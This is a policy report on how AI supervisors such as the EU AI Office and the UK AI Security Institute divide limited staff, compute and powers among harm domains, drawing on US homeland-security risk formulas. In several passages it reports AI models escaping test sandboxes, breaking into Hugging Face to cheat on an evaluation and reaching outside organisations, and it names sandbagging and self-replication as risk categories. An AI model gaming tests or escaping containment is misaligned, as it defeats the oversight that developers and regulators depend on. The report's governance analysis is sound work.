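# Allocating scarce AI oversight capacity across many possible harms

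## What has to be allocated, and why there is too little of it

AI oversight is the work of finding out what AI systems can do, how people use them and what harm results, early enough for someone to act on the findings. Regulators, public research institutes and safety teams inside AI companies do this work. A *supervisor* is any body that has to divide it among possible harms. A supervisor's *oversight capacity* is the staff, money, computing power, access and legal authority it can use to examine AI. A *harm domain* is a class of harm that the supervisor treats as a single item in its plans, such as cyber attacks, help with making biological weapons, fraud, discrimination in hiring, or AI systems acting outside their operators' control.

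Suppose a supervisor has forty specialists and assigns fifteen of them to cyberattacks for three months. Those fifteen can't work on fraud during that time, so fraud goes unexamined unless someone else covers it. Supervisors make such choices all the time, whether or not they write them down, and each choice leaves some harms unexamined.

In early 2026, Miles Brundage, who runs the AI auditing organisation AVERI, argued in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that there were too few qualified auditors to check hundreds of AI companies rigorously across the full range of risks. He preferred to concentrate on a narrow set of risks at a few dozen companies at most, and to make sure that the seventh most capable company had the biggest risks under control before anyone worried about the seventieth, though he granted that the seventieth might be dangerous within a year or so. Brundage has an interest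 in the demand for auditors, but the shortage he described also appears in the figures for public bodies.

### Evaluation and monitoring

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually before or around its release. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an August 2026 job advertisement from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a team that runs such tests. The team builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack, and capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. It runs new models from the leading developers through these tests before release, and it also tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Besides running the tests, people have to decide what each test should measure, equip the model with the tools a competent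 attacker would give it, and read the records afterwards to see whether a poor result came from a weak model or a badly built test.

*Monitoring* is the continuing observation of AI systems in use, including reports of incidents. It draws on usage logs, developers' disclosures, complaints and tips from insiders. Developers hold most of the logs, so an outside supervisor depends on what they share or what the law requires them to hand over. Unlike an evaluation, monitoring does not end, and every system that enters use adds to the work.

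The most obvious constraint on both is the supply of specialists. Most of the AI Security Institute's offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance. In autumn 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation, was advertising posts at $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. The Commission also hires only EU citizens, and its hiring procedures took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. However, the post of lead scientific adviser, which was vacant at the time, has since been filled.

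Security clearance narrows the pool further. The institute requires clearance for the post it advertised and normally expects candidates to have lived in the UK for the past five years. The requirement follows from the subject matter. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding document for the body, that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because such tests need access to very sensitive knowledge. Staff are therefore not interchangeable. A supervisor cannot move an uncleared expert on discrimination to biological weapons at short notice, however urgent the need, and a private auditor cannot simply take over the work.

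Computing power is a less visible limit. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests may understate the cyber risk of new models, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model may fail at a task with a small allowance of computation and succeed with a larger one, so an attacker with more money could get it to do what it failed to do in testing. A supervisor that spreads a fixed computing budget over twice as many harm domains therefore gets more results, but each is weaker evidence of safety.

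Time is also scarce. When a developer grants access before release, its launch date largely determines how long testing can last. The institute's advertisement called for working "at the speed of billion-dollar AI companies", and for a manager with the confidence to recommend stopping work that is not producing useful results. A team that spends a month building a better test does not run its existing tests during that month.

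### Staff, money and powers at three bodies

Legal authority varies most between supervisors, and the EU's AI Office now has the most. The Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Reports of its size differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The best figure comes from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, before the new powers took effect. She said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

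In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a smaller number, 36, for the staff of the evaluation unit. Virkkunen's "over 40" is also a count of one unit, and the two figures may describe the same group at different dates or under different definitions. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that 38 people were joining the Office. These are additional posts across the whole Office, so the closeness to Stan's 36 is a coincidence. A European Commission web page still gives the lower total of more than 125 staff in six units, which matches what Transformer reported in autumn 2025. A little over 40 is the number to start from when estimating how many people can test or question a frontier developer, because the total of 140 includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and staff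 who promote AI as well as those who regulate it.

Outside estimates of the need run well above that. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for 200 across the compliance and safety units. Neither estimate is definitive, because the number needed depends on how thorough the Office intends its oversight to be.

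The duties grew sharply on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over these providers took effect. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office shares enforcement of the Act's bans and transparency rules with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The European Commission wrote in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that much would depend on whether member states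 gave their authorities adequate resources. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*.

The Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers before the regulator. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. That number overstates the safety work. The 30-odd companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Virkkunen in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs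 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but questions about security went only to some developers of the most advanced models. The Office asked those developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the models after release. It left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

Requesting information takes the Office little effort because the company prepares the answers, though the Office still needs staff to read them. Evaluating a model takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work. The Commission describes informal compliance dialogues as its first choice, with its formal powers in reserve. That order is sensible for a unit of about 40 people, but it means that much of what the Office knows about a model will come from the company that made it.

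The limits of the Office's authority are also uncertain. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the AI Act may not cover models that escape during testing. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The Office wrote to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. These letters may well be the August requests, since Virkkunen described their subjects in nearly the same terms.

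The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical staff and no comparable law behind it. DSIT, its parent department, put the technical staff at over 100 in its annual report for 2025 to 2026. In August 2025, about 90 of the institute's roughly 250 staff were technical. The report also said the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. If the count of models starts at the institute's launch in 2023, the rate is about one a month. The government pledged the institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Access to models depends on agreements with the major developers. These have held so far, but a developer can presumably decline to renew. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

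The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Congress directed "up to" $10 million to it for fiscal 2026, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's budget office puts CAISI's current funding at $11.0 million and has requested $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Meanwhile, the administration's request for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole fell from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in statute, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even spread over four years, the British pledge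 would come to £60 million a year, several times CAISI's current funding.

Besides being short of money, CAISI may no longer be free to publish its test findings. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told it to stop. An executive order of 2 June had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Budd (2026) asked that CAISI be allowed to continue its work alongside them and to publish where possible. The classified process may well add to the country's total capacity for cyber testing, given the NSA's expertise, but it also makes it harder for other supervisors to learn what the American government has already covered. Bodies that cannot see each other's results are likely to repeat some tests and leave others undone.

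### Which harms, which developers, at what stage

A supervisor has to choose which harm domains to examine, which developers and models to examine, and when in a model's life to examine them. "Setting priorities" can mean any of these three decisions. The British team's remit treats each one separately, covering cybersecurity, autonomy and AI's ability to do AI research, in frontier and open-weight models, with much of the testing done before deployment. NIST's plans for CAISI mix the different kinds of decision in one list. Gates and Szakal list cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, which are harm domains, alongside the analysis of frontier Chinese models, which is a choice of developers and doesn't specify what to test those models for.

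It is important to keep the decisions apart because one can settle another without anybody noticing. A supervisor that starts by picking the five most capable developers has probably given up on much AI-assisted fraud, since fraudsters can do a lot with older or freely downloadable models. One that assigns all its staff to testing before release will see little of the harms that build up through use, such as manipulation over many conversations. One that waits until just before release to examine a model would have been too late for the July incidents, which happened while the companies were still testing.

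The Commission names five groups of large-scale harm for the most advanced models. Across 30 companies and three stages (development, the weeks before release, and use), a rough count gives 450 combinations, assuming only one model per company. Forty specialists with no other duties could spend less than five person-weeks a year on each. Many of the 30 companies do not make models in the most advanced class, which lowers the count, but the leading ones release several models a year, which raises it. In practice, a supervisor leaves most combinations uncovered and tries to choose well which ones to cover.

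### Homeland security as a precedent

The closest precedent is United States homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The federal government had to divide guards, inspectors and grants among airports, ports, bridges, chemical plants and stadiums, far more sites than it could protect. Large attacks had been so rare that past frequencies gave little guidance about the next one. Attackers could study the defences and strike where they were weak. Every state and city had reasons to want a share, and officials had to justify the division to Congress. AI supervisors face some version of all these problems. Their list of possible harms is long, the worst harms have few or no examples, criminals and hostile states adapt, and legislators ask why a particular danger went unwatched. Homeland security also has two decades of risk formulas, audits and published criticism of both, which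 AI oversight is too young to have.

The analogy is weak in several places. Many AI harms have no attacker, so reasoning about adaptive enemies does not fit them. A hiring system that discriminates, for example, does not search for the least guarded employer. The July incidents fall in between, since no terrorist or thief chose Hugging Face as a target, yet the models did search for a gap in their confinement. Nor are past events always scarce, because fraud and everyday misuse happen often enough to be counted. The protective measures differ too. A guard at a port can stop an intruder, but an evaluation stops nothing unless a developer or regulator acts on the result, so its value depends on their willingness to act and the powers they have. Finally, a risk score for a bridge can serve for years because the bridge changes little over decades. Developers replace their leading models within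 months, so a supervisor's ranking of harm domains from spring may be based on systems that few people still use by autumn.

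## Drawing up the list of harms

An organization has to list harms before it can score or compare them, and the form of the list determines much of the allocation. The US Department of Homeland Security's National Asset Database, an inventory of sites that an attack might damage, is an example. The department asked the states for entries in 2003 and again in 2004. *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database*, a June 2006 review by the department's Inspector General, found that states had applied their own criteria and that many had submitted places of local importance at most. The inventory held 77,069 entries, including a petting zoo, a popcorn factory and a mule parade. Indiana had 8,591 entries, New York 5,687 and California 3,212.

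The department replied that the database was only an inventory, from which it drew shorter lists of critical sites. That is a fair defence if everyone who uses the database understands this. But Eric Lipton reported in the *New York Times* that July that the department used the database to help divide antiterrorism grants. If every entry had carried equal weight, Indiana, with about 2 percent of the country's population, would have received 11 percent of the money. The Inspector General also found too few entries in some essential sectors. Such gaps are harder to notice than entries that obviously don't belong.

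### The splitting problem

Lists of AI harms are much shorter, so each line on them matters more. Suppose a supervisor divides forty specialists equally among four lines: cyber attacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Someone then points out that cyber attacks cover three subjects (finding flaws in software, breaking into networks and writing malicious code) and gives each its own line. An equal split across the six lines now gives cyber attacks twenty people instead of ten, although the danger has not changed.

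If capacity is divided equally among *n* lines, a harm domain with one line gets 1/*n* of it. Splitting that domain into *k* lines lengthens the list to *n* + *k* − 1 lines and raises the domain's share to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1). On the list of four, splitting one domain into three doubles its share, from a quarter to a half. On a list of 24, the same split nearly triples it, from 4.2 to 11.5 percent. Merging a domain's lines reduces its share.

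Few supervisors would divide their staff exactly equally across the list, but weaker versions of the habit are common, such as giving every line its own lead, a minimum set of tests and a paragraph in the annual report. A supervisor can check for the problem by splitting and merging a few lines on paper and recalculating the allocation. If the staff numbers change a lot, the allocation depends heavily on how the list is divided. One remedy is to set staff shares for a handful of broad domains and subdivide only within them, so that the cyber team can add sub-lines without taking anyone from biology. Someone still has to choose the broad domains, and that choice affects the allocation, but there are fewer of them to argue about.

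### The lists in use

The longest of the well-known lists is MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects 1,612 descriptions of risks from 65 existing classifications and sorts them into 24 types under seven headings. The types include discrimination, loss of privacy, scams, overreliance on AI, environmental harm, governance failures and the treatment of AI systems that might be able to feel.

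The repository is useful for finding harms that a shorter list has left out. Its makers did not build it for dividing staff line by line, and it would be a poor basis for doing so. Cyber attacks share one line with biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so if every line got an equal share of the forty specialists, fewer than two would cover all of these together. Ten would cover social, economic and environmental harms, which have six lines. Weighting each line by its number of entries would not help either, because that number depends on what authors chose to write about. Toxic content accounts for 8 percent of the entries and risks from several AI systems interacting for 3 percent, which may reflect little more than how long people have been writing about each subject.

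The EU's list is much shorter. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that provide the most advanced models must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

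OpenAI keeps two lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Below these are five "research" categories:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which is doing worse on a safety test than in real conditions
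- autonomous replication, where a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

A category's rank largely determines how much work it gets. For each tracked category, OpenAI maintains a threat model, sets capability thresholds and runs evaluations before every release the framework covers. For the research categories, it promises to develop threat models and better tests. A harm on neither list gets no evaluation under the framework.

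OpenAI wrote its other list, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the EU Code and a Californian statute, and it contains the same four risks as the Code. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold in the legal document is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A supervisor that merged several companies' lists would face the Inspector General's problem again, because each company would have used its own idea of what counts.

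Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment, which is the risk of a model acting against its operators' intentions. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that does AI research. It listed cyber operations as a subject for investigation but set no threshold for them. The policy still had a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met that threshold.

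| Harm | Slattery and colleagues | EU Code | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | One line, shared with cyber attack | Named, together with nuclear | Tracked | Named, together with nuclear |
| Cyber attack | One line, shared with weapons | Named | Tracked | Named |
| AI speeding up AI research | Part of "dangerous capabilities" | Part of loss of control | Tracked | One domain with misalignment |
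| Loss of control | Own line | Named | Several research categories | One domain with AI research |
| Manipulation of opinion | Spread over several lines | Named | Left out | Named, exploratory |
| Fraud | Own line | Not named | Left out | Left out |
| Discrimination | Two lines | Not named | Left out | Left out |

Fraud and discrimination happen every day, yet only the longest list gives them separate entries. The companies' frameworks deal only with severe harm, and both OpenAI and Google say they address other risks elsewhere. A public supervisor that adopted a company's list would exclude the same harms but might not have another process to address them.

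The companies also split and merge categories as their views change. In 2025 OpenAI split its older model autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. It tracked only self-improvement, because it considered the threat models for the other two not mature enough. In 2026 Google folded its separate misalignment domain into AI research. Either change may be justified, but if every domain got an equal share of the budget, Google's merger would have cut the combined share for misalignment and AI research from two fifths to a quarter.

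OpenAI's list may soon change again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The announcement came after OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

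### Tests for a workable list

Lines on the list should not overlap. In the MIT list, "dangerous capabilities" includes weapons development, cyber offence and persuasion, all of which also appear under other lines. Two teams could test the same thing, and any scoring would count the same harm twice. This matters in practice because the 272 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put both "dangerous capabilities" and the line for weapons and cyber attacks among the five most severe risks.

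Some overlap is unavoidable, because real incidents combine harms. The Hugging Face break-in was both a cyber attack and a case of models acting outside their operators' control, so it falls partly under a tracked category on OpenAI's list and partly under a research one. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that contain it. Yet Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped because, by the chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A supervisor cannot assign a team to every pair of harms on its list, but it can decide in advance which team takes the lead when an incident falls under two.

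It also helps if one kind of team can examine everything on a line. The familiar defence-policy grouping "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" does not meet this condition. A company can hire biologists and run laboratory studies, but it cannot do the same for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. OpenAI gave this as one reason for moving nuclear and radiological threats out of its tracked categories. The EU Code and Google keep all four together. A manager who sees staff assigned to that line may assume that someone is examining nuclear risk when the whole team is made up of biologists. The MIT line that combines weapons with cyber attacks has the same problem to a greater degree.

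Finally, the list should include a residual line for harms that nobody has named, because even careful authors leave out a lot. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered 8 of the 24 types on average, and none covered more than 19. The repository started with 23 types and later gained one for interactions between AI systems.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applied only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. This is a serious objection because nobody can write a threat model or a test for a harm that nobody has imagined. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a process for seeking out unknown risks, while the 2025 version relies on periodic reviews of the categories. Google likewise promises to keep assessing whether other domains should be added, and the EU Code requires a search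 for further risks.

Giving the search for unlisted harms its own line on the list is better than promising to review the list, because a review has no dedicated staff and people put it off when a release is due. Two of the forty specialists could read incident reports and try out new models without a fixed test, with the right to propose a new line when several findings fit nowhere on the list. They would often have little to show for a quarter's work, so a manager has to set their share of the staff in advance and protect it.

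### Persuasion, a contested line

In 2025 OpenAI and Google moved persuasion in opposite directions. OpenAI had tracked it since 2023. In April 2025 it adopted five criteria for tracked categories and took persuasion off the list. Under the criteria that OpenAI set out, a risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm
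- severe, in the sense of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars
- "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or cannot repair it afterwards

The company said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, stressing severity rather than going through them one at a time. A slow shift in public opinion would also be hard to fit under the last criterion. The company added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-made content.

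In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would still address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In this report's terms, OpenAI moved persuasion from evaluation to monitoring.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights manipulated media, who called downgrading persuasion a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that the change ignored context, since persuasion could be an existential danger to children, people who know little about AI or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems came close to posing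 them. But an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to address persuasion through terms of service, because it is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than a weapons or cyber attack.

Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added the harm that OpenAI had removed from its list, introducing a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted the definition: models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google told Axios that it had built new evaluations with human participants. A later study by Google DeepMind (2026) compared people who talked to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, people who talked to a model without such explicit instructions, and people who used no AI. It measured both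 their beliefs and their actions. Google still labels the threshold exploratory, and argues against costly security measures for such models because the harm would build up slowly and society has some defences.

Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament complained in spring 2025 that a draft of the EU's Code had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI must therefore assess persuasion under the Code, although the company's own list of risks leaves it out.

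Even OpenAI's legal list includes little analysis of manipulation. The company estimates probability and severity for the other three risks and describes three tiers of capability for each. It describes no tiers for manipulation and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A regulator can get a harm onto a company's list without getting the company to examine it closely.

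The evidence on how well models can persuade people has become much stronger since OpenAI's decision. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This weakens the argument that persuasion is too vague to measure, because donations can be observed. A team could run a smaller version of the trial on a new model, although recruiting people takes longer than running an automated test.

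Covert persuasion looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. There is therefore less evidence that an everyday assistant could quietly change its users' politics than that an openly persuasive system could. A shift of one point could still matter in a close election if it reached everyone and carried over to votes, but an experiment on one policy can't establish either.

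These results do not settle whether persuasion belongs on OpenAI's list, because the dispute is also about which harms count as severe. Even the most persuasive model might not cause thousands of deaths or irreparable damage, so a reader who accepts OpenAI's definition of severe harm can accept both studies and still leave persuasion out. Anyone who counts damage to elections as severe in itself, as the EU Code does, will include it.

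The case for a public supervisor including persuasion on its list is fairly strong, since large effects are now on record and few other bodies are in a position to follow them up. Most of the effort should probably go to monitoring, as OpenAI argues, because the harm depends on who uses a persuasive system, on whom, and how often. But developers hold the logs needed for monitoring, and a supervisor that left persuasion off its list would have nobody assigned to request them.

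### A public body narrows its list

The UK's AI Security Institute faced a similar choice about its whole remit. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, planning for it to study AI's effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

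The government presented this as a sharper focus rather than a new job, and argued that protecting people from malicious uses of AI would help the country adopt the technology and grow. There is also a good practical argument for the change. If, as the institute's founding document had argued, only governments can test for national security risks, every specialist who works on bias is one fewer for work that nobody else can do. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, and feared that a turn towards national security would leave a range of other harms unaddressed.

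The harms that remain on the list all involve an offender, usually a criminal or a hostile state, which suits an institute with ties to the police and the intelligence agencies. The severity of single events does not explain the new list, which keeps fraud, although most frauds are small, and drops discrimination. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that work on persuasion continued after the change.

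Discrimination by an AI system usually has no offender in that sense. Other British regulators have powers over it, notably the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office. But they mostly deal with systems already in use, and neither has the institute's arrangements with developers for testing models before release.

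## Scoring harms by threat, vulnerability and consequence

With a list in hand, a supervisor needs a way to compare the harms on it. In the 2000s the US Department of Homeland Security compared the terrorist risks facing American cities by estimating three quantities and multiplying them:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. If threat is a probability per year and consequence is a sum of money, the product of all three is the expected loss per year.

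When the formula is applied to AI misuse, threat becomes the chance that someone tries to cause a given harm with the help of an AI system. Vulnerability is the chance that the attempt leads to harm, which requires that the model is capable enough to help, its safeguards fail, and the offender gets past the victim's own defences. Consequence is the damage, minus whatever the offender would have caused without AI.

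Each factor needs different evidence. Monitoring and intelligence reports help estimate threat, evaluations help estimate part of vulnerability, and estimates of consequence usually have to come from outside specialists such as epidemiologists or hospital managers. A supervisor that only runs evaluations therefore has evidence for part of one factor and has to guess the rest.

Here are two harms with invented figures:

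| Harm | Threat (per year) | Vulnerability | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a hospital network | 0.8 | 0.25 | £50 million | £10 million |
| AI-assisted release of a biological agent | 0.01 | 0.02 | £50 billion | £10 million |

The two products are equal, but the separate estimates in the table are more useful than that result. "How dangerous is AI-assisted bioterrorism?" is too vague to argue about productively. Two specialists who disagree about the second row can find out whether they differ over how many people would try, how far a model would get them, or how many would die. The arithmetic is simple enough for a minister to check, and an auditor can ask a year later who supplied the 0.01 and on what grounds. OpenAI already estimates probability and severity for three of the risks in its legal framework, so some of the material for such a table exists.

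### The 2006 grants

*Homeland Security Grants* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the formula's use in detail. It covers how the Department of Homeland Security used the formula in dividing about $711 million for fiscal 2006 under the Urban Areas Security Initiative, a programme for cities at high risk of terrorist attack.

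The department calculated two kinds of risk for each city and added them. One of these, asset risk, came from the kinds of site in the area. Staff matched 38 types of site, such as dams and airports, with 14 attack scenarios, including a vehicle bomb and a nuclear explosion, to make 532 pairs. They based threat on intelligence about the intentions and abilities of the most capable terrorist group. Experts rated the vulnerability of each pair as 1, 2 or 3. For consequences, the department estimated how the attack most likely to succeed would affect health, the economy, strategic missions and public psychology.

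That last step could miss the worst attacks. Suppose a vehicle bomb at a chemical plant has a 60 percent chance of success and would kill 50 people, while sabotage has a 20 percent chance and would kill 1,000. The expected deaths are 30 for the bomb and 200 for sabotage, but the department's method would take its consequence figure from the bomb.

Geographic risk described the area as a whole. For threat, the department added up weighted counts, including FBI investigations, suspicious incidents and visitors from particular countries. For vulnerability, it used the number of international visitors and the miles of road on approved routes for nuclear waste. It based consequence mainly on population, military and defence sites, and large public events. So visitor numbers affected two of the three factors. GAO cited a warning from the research organisation RAND that no theory or evidence establishes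 which counts to include or how to weight them.

The department then combined the two:

*total risk = 0.5 × asset risk + 1.0 × geographic risk*

Officials said they gave geographic risk twice the weight because it reflected the possible loss of life. They ranked 90 candidate areas by total risk, and Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff chose a cut-off that made 35 of them eligible. Those 35 accounted for 85 percent of the total estimated risk. The department also made eligible 11 areas that had received money the year before.

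Next, panels of police officers, firefighters and other professionals scored each area's spending proposals for likely effectiveness. The department sorted the 46 areas into four groups, by higher or lower risk and higher or lower effectiveness, and decided how much money each group should get. Within that framework, a formula set each area's award, with risk counting for two thirds and effectiveness for one third. Chertoff made the final decision, and 70 percent of the money went to the two higher-risk groups.

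The 85 percent figure is hard to interpret. According to GAO, the department's risk scores were ordinal, so they ranked cities without showing how much the risks differed. Such scores can't meaningfully be added, so no group of cities can hold 85 percent of the total. Either the scores contained more information than the department claimed, or Chertoff could learn very little from the percentage.

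### New York's share

New York's grant fell by 40 percent, from $207.5 million to about $125 million. The whole programme had shrunk by 14 percent, which would explain about $30 million of the loss. The other $53 million or so came from the new scores and the department's decisions about how to use them. CBS News' *N.Y., D.C. Boil Over Security Cuts* (2006) described a federal worksheet that listed four major financial assets in New York and no national monuments or icons. The grant to Washington, the other city attacked in 2001, also fell by about 40 percent, while Louisville and Omaha received more.

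*How the Department of Homeland Security has explained its funding cuts*, from the office of New York congresswoman Carolyn B. Maloney, collects the department's explanations from the press and adds hostile commentary. Chertoff said that New York's 2005 grant had been artificially high, to make up for a very low one in 2004. New York received $150 million in 2003, $47 million in 2004 and $207.5 million in 2005, an average of $135 million, so the 2006 grant was only about $10 million below the average. Maloney's office pointed out that the average was that low only because of 2004, a year that Chertoff himself had criticised. New York received a quarter of the money in both 2003 and 2005, and 18 percent in 2006.

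Tracy Henke, the assistant secretary in charge of grants, explained the worksheet's zero for monuments by saying that the department had counted the Brooklyn Bridge as a bridge and the Empire State Building as a tall building. Chertoff added that an occupied office building counted for more than a monument would. Officials did leave the Statue of Liberty out of the city's score, partly because it is federal property. The weakness in the method was that the department scored types of site rather than individual ones. It therefore treated the Empire State Building as a generic tall building, although the building's fame is presumably what would attract a terrorist.

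Chertoff also compared New York to a house whose front door already had plenty of locks, and said the next ones should go on the back door and the windows. This argument is sensible, but it does not come from the risk score, because the formula has no term for what additional protection would achieve.

Brookings' *Homeland Security Funding*, an opinion piece from the time, accepted that several of the department's arguments were strong but called the method flawed. It still preferred risk-based grants to a guaranteed minimum for every state. That seems fair, since a guaranteed minimum doesn't take risk into account.

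GAO's main finding was that the department had limited knowledge of how its own judgements affected the results. For example, in 2005 the department counted only what lay within city limits, but in 2006 it merged neighbouring cities and added a ten-mile buffer, which brought suburbs and outlying nuclear plants into many cities' scores. Officials concluded that this had lowered the relative risk of New York and Washington, but they could not say by how much because they had changed the model and the data at the same time. The choice of boundaries affected which cities got money, just as splitting one entry on a list of harms into several can affect how oversight is allocated.

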